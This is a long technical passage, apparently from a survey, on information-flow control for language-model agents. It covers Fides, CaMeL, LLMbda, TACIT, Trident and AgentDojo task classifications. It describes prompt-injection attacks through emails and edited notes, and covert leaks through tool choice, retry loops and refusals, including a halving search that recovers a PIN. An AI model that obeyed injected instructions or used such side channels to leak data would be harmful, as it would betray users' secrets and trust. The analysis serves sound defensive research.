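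(After reading "no", the model might not request a post at all, in which case step 4 has no argument to use. Schoepe and colleagues allow extracted functions that are undefined for some states, and compare only the states for which they are defined.)

As a side effect of this change, anything the model writes into an argument counts as an explicit flow, because the model's whole computation is now a single step inside the extracted function. Suppose the agent posts "3 p.m." if the merger is on and "4 p.m." if it's off. In a script with an `if`, that was an implicit flow and satisfied explicit secrecy. In the agent loop, the model turns "yes" into "3 p.m." in one step, much as a conditional expression would, so the run violates explicit secrecy.

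The name of the tool is still part of the command, though. If the agent answers a public invitation by calling one tool to accept or another to decline, and neither takes an argument, then its choice can reveal the merger without violating explicit secrecy. The results for five kinds of run are:

| What the agent does | Definition as written | Conversation in the state | Confidentiality policy as stated |
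|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file and posts its text | satisfied | violated | blocks |
| Reads the file and posts a time that depends on it | satisfied | violated | blocks |
| Reads the file and posts the canteen menu, whatever the file says | satisfied | satisfied | blocks |
| Reads the file, then accepts or declines an invitation depending on it | satisfied | satisfied | allows |
| Copies the file to the board by name, without reading it | violated | violated | allows |

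A sound check should be at least as strict as the definition. When the state includes the conversation, the policy meets this requirement in every row except the last, where it ignores what the tool reads. The policy blocks the canteen menu unnecessarily, for the same reason that an ordinary taint tracker blocks `output h − h`.

The invitation leaks information, and both ignore this leak. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer "limited information" from the agent's decisions. One choice between two tools reveals at most one bit, but explicit secrecy doesn't limit how many choices the agent makes, and fifty of them can reveal fifty bits.

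### A version of the claim that holds

If the loop also checks what tools read, one can prove the missing soundness theorem for the revised definition. Let the loop compute ℓ before each call, and refuse the call if ℓ is secret and W(f) contains a public variable. Take any run that passes, and replay its steps from two datastores that agree on all public data. After every step, anything that carries the label L has the same value in both replays:

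- **At the start**, the public data is the same by assumption, and so is Alice's request.
- **After a query**, the response is labelled L only if the whole history is. The histories are then the same in both replays, so the model gives the same response.
- **After a tool call**, the result and the variables that the tool may write are labelled L only if the arguments and everything the tool may read are. The tool then has the same inputs in both replays and produces the same outputs.

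The check lets a call write to public variables only with the label L, so the public variables match throughout and the run satisfies explicit secrecy.

Each step of this argument depends on an assumption, and most of these assumptions can fail in practice. The first step assumes that the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that somebody may have shared the email more widely. In that case the label is too strict, which is harmless, but a label that is too permissive, such as a secret file marked as public, invalidates the proof.

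The second step requires a deterministic model, which Costa and colleagues assume. Their own definition hardly needs this assumption because it fixes the model's output as a constant, but the revised definition does, because a model that samples its words could produce different outputs for the same prompt in the two replays. One solution is to treat the random numbers used for sampling as another input and keep them the same in both replays.

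The last step requires R(f) and W(f) to be complete, which is easy to achieve for a tool that reads one file but hard for one that runs arbitrary shell commands. The step also requires tools to do what their descriptions say, so Kolluri and colleagues count tool implementations as trusted, along with the user and the planner's model. The guarantee covers only what an attacker can see in the model of the system, which excludes timing and the length of network packets.

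The theorem also requires the confidentiality check on every tool that writes to a public variable. The policy that Kolluri and colleagues use requires only a trusted context or a passed confidentiality check, so an agent in a trusted context may post the merger file on the board. That policy therefore guarantees at most explicit secrecy, except for anything the agent releases in a trusted context.

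The same proof works for integrity, with U in place of H and T in place of L. It shows that no operation in the run moved untrusted data into a trusted variable. The integrity policy also checks label(f), so in the basic planner Mallory's email can't determine whether the agent accepts or declines an invitation, if both count as consequential actions. The confidentiality policy doesn't check label(f), so the merger file can determine that choice.

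### Fides in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Developers can use a simplified version of this loop in Microsoft's Agent Framework, whose core package has included Fides since version 1.3.0. The Fides integration works only in Python so far. Instead of reader sets, it uses three confidentiality levels: public, private, and user identity, which covers personal data and credentials. It keeps one context label for the run and checks each call against that label.

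The two policies have become settings on individual tools. A tool with `accepts_untrusted` set to false can't run once the context is untrusted, and one with `max_allowed_confidentiality` set to public can't run once the context is private. In the bug-report example in Microsoft's documentation, the tool that writes files has the integrity setting, which blocks an injected instruction to overwrite a file. The tool that posts comments has only the confidentiality setting, so by the documented rules, a malicious report could still get the agent to post a misleading comment, because the report is untrusted but public.

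The framework also departs from line 8 of the loop. A developer can declare that everything a tool returns is trusted, and according to Microsoft's documentation, this overrides the labels of the tool's inputs. That is reasonable for a tool that reads a company database, but if a developer did it for a translation tool, the translation of Mallory's email would be labeled trusted. The original email would normally have made the context untrusted already, so the mistake matters most when the system has hidden the original from the main model.

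Missing labels are a more likely problem. When Microsoft released the feature, it said that results from unlabelled tools count as trusted and public. Its documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. The default does fail closed for integrity, since an unlabelled mail reader makes the context untrusted, but it fails open for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the salaries it returns count as public and the agent may post them. For tools on outside servers, Microsoft elsewhere suggests a safer rule of labelling results as private whenever the tool requires the user to log in.

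A developer can also have the system ask a user to approve violations instead of blocking them, or log violations without blocking them. The guarantee then doesn't cover violations that a user approves, and in logging mode it doesn't cover any calls.

GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental version too. It updates a context label after each tool result and attaches the label to each call. The GitHub server that supplies many of its tools labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The trusted label will sometimes be wrong, for instance if an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository. Microsoft says that Copilot CLI so far enforces policies only for selected tools from that server. The agent therefore doesn't yet meet the first of Anderson's requirements for a reference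 monitor, since some of its actions never reach the check.

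## Noninterference for agents that run a language model

An agent that satisfies explicit secrecy can still reveal the merger by accepting or declining an invitation. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues decided against requiring it because they expected that enforcing it would essentially forbid every publicly visible tool call once the agent has read a secret.

### Why noninterference looks too strict

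They make the argument in a single sentence, but their model of the planning loop supplies the premises:

1. When a tool reads a secret, its result enters the conversation.
2. The model's next response may depend on anything in the conversation.
3. Nobody can trace that dependence reliably enough to exclude part of the conversation.
4. An attacker can see which calls write to public places.

The secret may therefore affect whether the agent makes a public call and which one it makes. A monitor that guarantees noninterference can't rule this out from one run, so it has to block all public calls from then on, including the one for the canteen menu.

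The second premise describes how language models work, and the invitation illustrates the fourth. The third is open to some doubt. Costa and colleagues mention a technique that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the model no longer reads the other messages. But the technique chooses the messages after examining all of them, so whether it includes the merger file may depend on the file's contents. That choice can leak information, and noninterference would have to account for it.

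The first premise is a design choice. The basic planner puts every tool result into one conversation, but an agent doesn't have to work that way. Garby and colleagues reply to the argument by letting a program use several conversations, so that the one used for planning never has to include the protected data.

### Conversations that a program can fork and clear

Their language, LLMbda, extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. It adds a current conversation with a model and four operations on it:

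- `send` adds a prompt to the conversation.
- `recv` samples the model's response, adds it to the conversation, and runs it as an expression. The response can be a plain value or new code.
- `fork` runs an expression on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps only the result.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

The shorthand `@p` sends the prompt p and receives the response. In simplified notation, this program prepares a confidential briefing and then publishes the menu:

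```
merger := read("merger.txt")
brief := fork (clear; @("Summarise for the board: " + merger))
save_privately(brief)
menu := @"Write a notice of Friday's canteen menu"
publish(menu)
```

Every value and every conversation has a label. A conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. On the second line, the copy receives the merger file, which raises the copy's label to H, so `brief` also gets the label H. The original conversation never receives the file, so it keeps the label L. The model writes the menu in the original conversation, so the menu has the label L and the program may publish it.

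Without the fork, reading the file would raise the only conversation to H, and the program could not publish the menu. In LLMbda, a conversation that has read a secret can't produce public output, but the rest of the agent can continue. Forking doesn't help if the public notice has to depend on the merger, because noninterference forbids that in any design.

Labeling data isn't enough when the model writes code. LLMbda therefore runs each response with a program-counter label equal to the label of the conversation that produced it. If a conversation labeled H returns code, everything the code computes, even a constant, has a label of at least H. The noninterference guarantee holds regardless of what the model writes or how the parser interprets it.

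LLMbda applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to changes to a conversation. A program may send, receive or clear only if its program-counter label is no higher than the conversation's label. Public code may send the merger file to a public conversation, because the conversation's label then rises to H whatever the file contains. Code inside a branch that depends on the file may not send even a constant prompt to a public conversation. This restriction prevents the untaken-branch leak found in CaMeL.

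The same rules protect integrity. Garby and colleagues rebuilt an example in which a user asks an agent to send a meeting reminder, and an email in the mailbox contains an injected request for a cancellation. An agent that used a single conversation sent the cancellation. In the LLMbda version, the model wrote the code before the program read any email. The code fixed the subject and body of the message and used a forked, empty conversation to extract the sender's address. This version sent the reminder as intended.

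The sending tool in this example checks that the subject and body are trusted, so no injected text can change them. It doesn't check the recipient's address, which comes from the untrusted email. An attacker might therefore redirect the reminder without violating the policy, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

### Comparing distributions instead of runs

Language models usually sample their responses, so an agent may publish two different notices when it starts from the same data. A difference between two runs therefore does not prove that a secret had any effect. The definition of noninterference has to compare the probabilities of the public outcomes.

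For each starting state, these probabilities form a sub-distribution. They may add up to less than 1 because some runs loop forever, crash or stop at a failed check, and the missing probability is the probability of nontermination. Let μ and ν be the sub-distributions for two starting states that differ only in protected data.

The strictest definition requires μ = ν. This also forbids secrets from affecting whether the program finishes, which LLMbda can't guarantee because it sometimes stops a program inside a secret branch. Garby and colleagues tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this was the wrong definition. They then applied a general method for making information-flow definitions ignore termination, from *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022).

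The result is a condition called compatibility. Two sub-distributions are compatible if some third one, ω, is at least as large as both for every outcome:

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Two sub-distributions μ and ν are compatible when some sub-distribution ω is at least as large as both for every outcome, meaning that the two could become equal if more of their runs finished. The smallest candidate for ω takes the larger of μ(q) and ν(q) for each outcome q, so it's enough to check that these larger values add up to at most 1. A program satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference if any two starting states that differ only in protected data give compatible sub-distributions.

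For example, suppose an agent announces a staff meeting at 3 p.m. with probability 0.6 and at 4 p.m. with probability 0.4 when the merger is off. Two versions of the agent behave differently when it's on:

| | 3 p.m. | 4 p.m. | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger off, either version | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Merger on, version A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Merger on, version B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

For version A, the larger values add up to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so it satisfies the definition. The secret has only stopped some runs. If we compared only finished runs, 3 p.m. would have probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 with the merger on and 0.6 with it off, and we would reject version A. For version B, the larger values add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so it violates the definition. The merger has made 4 p.m. more likely, which can't result from stopping runs.

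Compatibility also limits how different the public outcomes can be. Write Δ for the statistical distance ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|, and d(μ) and d(ν) for the probabilities of nontermination. Then

Δ ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2.

The derivation uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. The larger values therefore add up to 1 − (d(μ) + d(ν))/2 + Δ, and compatibility means that this total is at most 1. Version A has Δ = ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which equals its average nontermination, (0 + 0.2)/2. Version B has Δ = 0.25, but its average nontermination is only 0.05.

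If every run finishes, the bound is zero and the public outcomes must have identical probabilities. If the model is deterministic, the definition reduces to ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference. After deriving the definition, Garby and colleagues found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property in 2011, for programs that flip coins.

The bound is weak for a program that often fails. Suppose an agent picks 3 p.m. or 4 p.m. with equal probability, then deliberately triggers a block unless it picked 3 p.m. and the merger is on, or picked 4 p.m. and the merger is off. It publishes a 3 p.m. notice half the time when the merger is on, and a 4 p.m. notice half the time when the merger is off. These sub-distributions are compatible, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, yet anyone who sees a notice can tell from the time whether the merger is on.

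### The proof, and what Lean has checked

To prove that every LLMbda program satisfies the definition, Garby and colleagues construct a suitable ω. They define a second way of running programs, which skips protected computations. As soon as a computation's label rises above what the observer may see, this version returns an empty dummy value and moves on. The proof needs three facts about it:

- **Skipping never makes a public outcome less likely.** A protected computation can't change anything public, so leaving it out only removes opportunities for the run to get stuck.
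- **Skipping gives the same result for both starting states.** They differ only in protected data, which the skipping version never uses.
- **The probabilities still add up to at most 1.**

The skipping version's sub-distribution is therefore at least as large as both μ and ν, so μ and ν are compatible. For the agent that guesses a time, the skipping version leaves out the deliberate block and publishes each time with probability 0.5.

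Smith and Alpízar obtained their ω by deleting the protected commands from the program's text. That doesn't work for an agent, because the model writes some of the code during the run and the labels aren't known in advance. The skipping version instead determines what to leave out as the program runs.

The definitions, the proof and the interpreter are all in Lean, and the interpreter that Lean has checked is also the software that calls the model. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that run code the model has just written. Lean has also checked a proof that drawing the model's answers at random and running the interpreter on them produces exactly the distribution of outcomes that the definition describes.

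This connection assumes that each answer is a fresh sample that depends only on the conversation sent to the model. If a provider carried memories from one conversation to another, `clear` would no longer remove everything the model had read. Lean also treats the network call as an unknown function, so the proof doesn't cover the code that makes it. Developers still have to label their data sources correctly and put the right checks in their tools. (A related theorem shows that secrets stay protected even if a program relabels untrusted data as trusted.)

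### Refusals and retries

Whether a run finishes can reveal about one bit. The proof makes this more precise, though the paper doesn't state the result. Suppose an attacker wants to guess a four-digit PIN, with all 10,000 possibilities equally likely. The attacker sees either a public outcome or nothing, and picks the most likely PIN in each case. The same ω covers every PIN, so the attacker's chance of success is at most

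(Σ ω(q) + 1) / 10,000 ≤ 2 / 10,000,

where the extra 1 accounts for runs that don't finish. One run can therefore at most double the chance of guessing correctly.

Repeated runs can do much more. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, but it sits inside an ordinary Python loop that asks the model for new code when an attempt fails. The loop has no labels, so the next attempt starts as if nothing secret had influenced it. Suppose one attempt contains

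```
if pin < 5000 then publish("test")
```

If the PIN is below 5000, the interpreter blocks the call, and otherwise the attempt passes. Software that reruns such tests can find the PIN in at most 14 attempts by halving the remaining range each time. The PIN is then an ordinary public value, even though the interpreter enforced its policy correctly in every run. CaMeL limits this leak by censoring the error messages it returns to the model, but it offers no formal guarantee. As with the untaken-branch leak, the model would have to write the tests by mistake or be compromised.

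A similar problem arises when a monitor reports a refusal to the model and lets it try something else. The report has to carry the label of whatever data determined the refusal. Otherwise, the pattern of refusals can leak information about protected data to the model.

Putting the retry loop inside LLMbda keeps labels attached to error messages, but it can also prevent the agent from using code it has repaired. If an attempt fails after reading an untrusted file, the error message may be untrusted too. Once the model reads that message, any code it writes runs as untrusted, and tools that require trusted input reject it.

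Garby and colleagues solve this with a practice phase in their agent, Randori. The model first writes code for an artificial bank account, where the payment tool does nothing and reading any file returns a fixed placeholder. Errors can go back to the model safely because they don't depend on the real data. When the code works, or the agent has used up its retries, the model writes a final version and the agent runs it on the real account. The agent doesn't repeat this run, so a failure partway through can't make it pay the same bill twice.

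Practice doesn't catch every problem. The model may copy a payment description that exists only in the artificial account, so the final prompt warns against this. Practice runs don't raise information-flow errors, so a program that worked in one may still be blocked when it runs on real data. If Alice then asks for the same task again, her retries form a loop that the system doesn't track, and each repetition can reveal a little more information.

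### Tools inside the program

LLMbda treats mailboxes and bank accounts as values inside the program. A tool is a function that takes the current state and returns an updated one. In the tests, Python code copied the final state back to the simulated bank after the program finished.

An outside observer can distinguish this from real external effects, even if, as Garby and colleagues argue, the agent can't. In the model, a run that gets stuck has no final state and reveals nothing public except its failure to finish. A real email goes out as soon as the agent sends it, even if the agent then gets stuck.

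With real emails, a program that counts upwards and hangs at a secret number can therefore reveal a whole PIN in a single run. The theorem's limit of about one bit doesn't apply, because the observer sees output from a run that never finishes. A deployment could restore the limit by holding back all public effects until the run ends, but only for tasks that don't need a reply from outside before then. The paper lists a better model of external tools and data as future work.

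### Checking the code before it runs

A compiler can reject an unsafe program before it touches any real data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with a system called TACIT, in which the agent acts by writing Scala programs. TACIT relies on capabilities, which are values that permit an effect, such as a file handle that permits writing. Scala's compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities the function might use.

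TACIT puts each secret in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can compute with the contents only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, and that function may not use any capabilities. With `board` as a handle for the public board, the compiler accepts the first of these lines and rejects the second:

```
merger.map(text => text.toUpperCase)
merger.map(text => { board.write(text); text })
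```

The result of `map` is wrapped too. Code that depends on the secret has to stay inside such functions, which can't change variables outside themselves, so code that leaks the secret through an untaken branch doesn't compile. The compiler checks both branches without knowing the secret.

As in LLMbda, the planning model doesn't need to read the secret. When the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the model gets only a placeholder. The program can send wrapped text to a separate trusted model to summarize, and the summary comes back wrapped. This requires that the trusted model's service not retain its inputs, which is similar to the assumption behind `clear`.

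Compile errors depend on the program's text and types, so TACIT can return them to the planning model without revealing what a secret contains. This achieves part of what Randori's practice phase does, without an artificial account. Some failures still happen at run time, for example if a function divides by a number in a secret file that turns out to be zero. TACIT turns exceptions into values that it can wrap like other secrets. It doesn't cover timing or termination, so a function could still leak one bit by looping forever if the merger is on.

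Run-time tracking can label text that a model has read, as the basic planner's context label and LLMbda's conversation labels do. Odersky and colleagues argue that run-time tracking loses a value's labels once the value enters a model's conversation as text, but this isn't a general limit. It can happen if a system labels only program variables.

TACIT also offers less protection for integrity. Its planning model may read untrusted text and then write more code, so an injected instruction can influence any action that the agent's capabilities permit. If Alice's agent is allowed to email Carol, Mallory could try to make it send Carol a false claim. The compiler would stop the agent from including wrapped secrets in the email, but it wouldn't detect that the claim came from Mallory.

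*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes a related approach with Haskell, whose types record the effects a program may have. In one example, an agent builds a bibliography that may contain only entries from the DBLP database. Only the function that fetches an entry from DBLP can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the file accepts only values of that type. If the model invents an entry and tries to write it to the file, the program doesn't compile. The model receives the type error and tries again.

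The surrounding application and its retry logic are also written in Haskell, which avoids an untracked layer like the loop around CaMeL. The agent can write its program in stages. Generated code can inspect a result and call the model again, and the compiler checks the new code against the type expected at that point.

To control information flow, the system combines types with run-time checks from an existing Haskell library called LIO. LIO keeps a current label, raises it as the program reads data, and checks it at run time. The types ensure that the agent's code can't bypass LIO's operations. A function called `toLabeled` runs part of the program separately and returns a sealed result without raising the outer program's label, much as `fork` does in LLMbda. A sub-agent inside it can read Mallory's email and then call any tool that its raised label still permits.

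LIO checks labels as the program runs, so it can refuse an action even after the compiler has accepted the code. These refusals can depend on protected data, so any software that retries after them must be tracked too. Zhou and colleagues prove that their agents have any property that Haskell guarantees for all well-typed programs, and LIO has its own soundness proofs. The core of Scala's capability checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say they still need a proof for the restricted language that TACIT uses. Garby and colleagues point out that neither system yet has a machine-checked theorem about the complete agent.

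## Which tasks a planner can complete under a strict flow policy

If the model that plans for Alice never reads her incoming email, an email from Mallory can't redirect it. But the model also can't act on a meeting request from Dana, the supplier, even if Alice wants it to. How much an agent can do under a strict integrity policy therefore depends on the task. Costa and colleagues define tasks precisely enough to prove which ones an agent can't complete under such a policy.

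### Tasks and what it means to complete one

In this definition, a task t consists of the user's request, a list of tools, and a set D of datastores that the agent might face. For each datastore d, ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task there. Every sequence ends with a response to the user. Model queries don't count as actions, so the planner may make any number of them between tool calls.

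A planner realises a task if it solves it from every datastore in D. If run(d) is the sequence of actions that the planning loop performs from d, this means

run(d) ∈ ⟦t⟧(d) for every d in D.

The run also depends on the model. To study the planner separately, Costa and colleagues sometimes ask only whether some model, such as an oracle that always chooses the best call, would make the run succeed.

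A task is data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it for every datastore. Ignoring model queries, that is

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, over all d in D.

Any other task is data-dependent. Forwarding the latest three emails to Carol is meant to be data-independent, because the agent reads three emails and sends them on, whatever they contain. But the definition, taken literally, excludes this task, because a call in the paper's formal model includes the full text of its arguments, which differs between mailboxes. The task counts as data-independent only if the sequence records references, such as "the result of the first call", instead of the text itself. The rest of this section uses that interpretation.

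A task's class also depends on the tools available. No fixed sequence of mail commands can summarise emails, but a fixed sequence can if one of the tools is a language model that summarises text.

### Reading results or storing them in variables

Costa and colleagues compare planners using an informal rule: the model must generate each tool call from trusted inputs alone. This is more lenient than the integrity policy described earlier, because it covers the choice of the call and allows untrusted arguments. Suppose that email bodies are untrusted, that Carol may read all the emails, and that Alice makes one of three requests:

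- Forward my latest three emails to Carol.
- Summarise my latest three emails and send Carol the summary.
- If one of my latest three emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar.

The basic planner can complete all three tasks, but it breaks the rule whenever it sends a message or creates an event, because the model has already read the emails. If no email asks for a meeting, the planner stops after reading and does not break the rule.

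A variable-passing planner stores each tool result in its own memory and gives the model only a name for it. The model can use the name as an argument, and the planner substitutes the stored text just before the call runs. Forwarding then takes two calls:

```
emails := read_emails(3)
send_message(Carol, emails)
```

The model chose both calls without seeing any of the emails, so the planner follows the rule. The call has the label T, although its second argument has the label U.

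This planner can't summarize text that the model hasn't seen. It can use a tool that opens a variable and puts its contents into the conversation, but then the model writes the sending call after reading untrusted text. The meeting task has the same problem.

Fides hides a result in a variable only when adding it to the conversation would raise the context label. If the senders and dates of emails are trusted but the bodies aren't, the model sees the senders and dates, with variables in place of the bodies. The context label stays as low as if the planner had hidden everything.

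### A second model that reads but cannot act

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison's design assumes that it could start following an attacker's instructions at any time. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes data between them. For Alice's summary, this works as follows:

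1. The controller gives Alice's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for three emails, and the controller stores them as `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller inserts the emails into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks to send `$VAR2` to Carol, and the controller inserts the text and sends it.

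The privileged model has seen only Alice's request and two variable names, so the planner follows the rule. Mallory can still spoil the summary, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return an empty one.

The meeting task remains out of reach. The quarantined model can work out whether an email asks for a meeting, but its answer goes into a variable, and the privileged model has to know the answer to decide what to do next. If it opens the variable, its next call depends on untrusted data. (Willison and Costa and colleagues both allow an exception for answers from a small fixed set, such as yes or no.)

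Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a later feature that accidentally shows untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

### Writing the whole plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this pattern into CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes CaMeL's program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter gives each value labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. Policies check these labels before a tool runs. For example, a policy might allow an email to be sent automatically if the recipient's address is trusted and require the user's approval otherwise.

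In simplified notation, a plan for the meeting task could be:

```
emails := read_emails(3)
wanted := quarantined("Does one of these ask for a meeting?", emails)
if wanted then
  details := quarantined("Extract the date, time and people", emails)
  set_event(details)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before the program reads any email. It therefore generates `set_event` from trusted input, as the rule requires, but whether that line runs depends on the emails.

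Fides effectively writes such a program one line at a time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and Fides used 29.6 times as many because it sends the whole history to the planning model again at every step. But a step-by-step planner can read trusted results as they arrive and revise its plan, while a code-first planner has to anticipate them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a code-first planner even needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, because it writes the code that processes a result before it has seen one.

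| Planner | Forward three emails | Summarise and send them | Create a meeting if an email asks for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every result | Breaks the rule when it sends | Breaks the rule when it sends | Breaks the rule when it creates the event |
| Stores results in variables | Follows the rule | Must open the emails, then breaks the rule when it sends | Must open the emails, then breaks the rule when it creates the event |
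| Adds a quarantined model | Follows the rule | Follows the rule | Must open the answer, then breaks the rule when it creates the event |
| Writes the plan as code first | Follows the rule | Follows the rule | Writes the call from trusted input, but the emails decide whether it runs |

### Why no planner can do the third task

More ingenuity would not change the last column. The argument for this follows from the definitions in the paper by Costa and colleagues, though it isn't in the paper. Take two datastores d₁ and d₂ that agree on all trusted data, and suppose that no single sequence of consequential calls solves the task on both. Let C(d) be the sequence of consequential calls that the planner makes from d.

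1. If the planner's consequential calls don't depend on untrusted data, then C(d₁) = C(d₂).
2. If the planner realises the task, then C(d₁) solves it on d₁ and C(d₂) solves it on d₂.
3. The same sequence would then solve the task on both, which contradicts the assumption.

The planner therefore fails on at least one of them. In the meeting task, suppose d₁ contains an email in which Dana asks to meet on Friday, and d₂ contains an email she sent at the same time that only thanks Alice for an order. The planner creates an event in both cases or in neither.

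Random choices don't help much. Suppose the planner creates the correct event for d₁ with probability p. Since p can't depend on the untrusted email, it is the same on d₂, where that event is wrong, so the planner succeeds on d₂ with probability at most 1 − p. It therefore succeeds at most half the time on at least one of the two. If the email could name any one of four people to invite, the planner would succeed at most a quarter of the time in the worst case.

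*Trident* (2026) proves the first step for an actual design. Its monitor measures, in bits, how much information the planner receives from untrusted data. If the allowance is zero, every attacker input leads to the same observable sequence of proposals and calls, once the model's random choices and the user's decisions are fixed. A Lean proof covers this result. With a zero allowance, Trident therefore can't complete the meeting task either.

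Costa and colleagues explain that a task is data-dependent when two datastores require different calls or responses, but their formula differs slightly from this explanation. Suppose Alice wants any free meeting room, and the free rooms might be A and B, B and C, or A and C. Any two of these cases have a room in common, but no room is free in all three. The task is therefore data-dependent under the formula, even though no two datastores conflict. If the availability comes from an untrusted source, the argument still holds when applied to all three cases together, because a planner that books the same room each time fails in at least one of them.

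### What the argument leaves open

A planner may act on differences in trusted data. Costa and colleagues found an example in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. One banking task tells the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, and the planner had hidden the untrusted descriptions in variables. The model decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without opening any description. The task is data-dependent, but the call depended only on trusted data. (A large payment isn't necessarily suspicious, so the model may simply have guessed well.)

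This exception works only if the labels are correct. In another of their examples, the agent has to add someone to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner hid the channel names and the messages, but the model could still see how many messages each channel had, and picked an empty one. Anyone who can post to a channel can change that number, yet the planner treated it as trusted. *Trident* avoids this by hiding the lengths of untrusted lists or counting them against the planner's allowance. It also treats the sender of an email as untrusted if the agent found the email by searching message bodies, since the text of a body can affect which email the search returns.

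A planner may also pass on untrusted values that the model hasn't read. The call refers to these values by name, so the same call can send different emails when run on different datastores. This lets the planner complete the forwarding task, but it also gives an attacker control over the argument. The CaMeL paper raised this objection to Willison's design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute their own. The agent makes exactly the call that the privileged model planned, and the document goes to the attacker.

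A separate policy for each argument can prevent this. Fides can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message body. In the AgentDojo tests, however, Costa and colleagues' policy for consequential calls didn't check the labels of arguments, even for bank transfers. A task therefore counts as data-independent if the planner can complete it without reading untrusted data, but that doesn't make the task safe. A policy that required every argument to be trusted would block the forwarding task too.

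The argument also applies only to the planner's consequential calls. Alice could instead ask whether anyone wants a meeting. The quarantined model would put its answer in a variable, the software would show it to Alice, and she could create the event herself. Or a developer could write a tool that takes the emails and creates an event if one of them contains a meeting request. The planner would make the same call every time, so the task would be data-independent by definition, but Mallory could still cause the tool to create an event.

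### Why a stronger model does not help

The argument applies to any model. If a planner hides every difference between d₁ and d₂, even an oracle gets the same input in both cases and has no basis for choosing different calls.

A stronger model can complete more tasks within the planner's limits. With GPT-4o, Fides sometimes confused variable names. In one task it fetched a list of Slack channels although the request already named the channel, which made the context untrusted unnecessarily. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled variables better. With policy checks on, switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised the completion rate from 41% to 68% in the travel environment, where 90% of the tasks are data-independent. In banking, where 43.8% are data-dependent, the rate rose only from 52.5% to 56.2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the newer models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 also generally lost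 less performance under CaMeL's code-first planning than weaker models did.

### How many tasks are data-dependent

Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by hand:

| Environment | Number of tasks | Data-independent without a quarantined model | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
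| Banking | 16 | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 21 | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

These percentages correspond to 26 tasks that need only variables, 51 that also need a quarantined model, and 20 that are data-dependent. The quarantined model helps most with the travel tasks, making 18 of the 20 data-independent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is very close to what an attacker wants from a prompt injection.

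The password example shows that the rule doesn't block all 20 data-dependent tasks. AgentDojo also doesn't measure how often real users make such requests. A planner that never adapts to untrusted data could still complete most of the benchmark, so *Trident* introduces another one, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. In 22 tasks, the user names the action, and the content determines whether a condition is met or which option to choose. In 18, the content determines which actions to take and how many. The other three are requests such as "do what this email says". For requests like these three, no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants.

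### Control-flow integrity

CaMeL's plan for the meeting task works if the policy lets `set_event` run. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the agent calls `set_event` on d₁ but not on d₂, so its calls depend on untrusted data. If the interpreter gives the call the condition's label, as it would with program-counter labels, `set_event` becomes untrusted and a strict policy blocks it. On ReplanInject, CaMeL's policy denied a call because it depended on untrusted data in 574 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, although the call contained nothing from the attacker.

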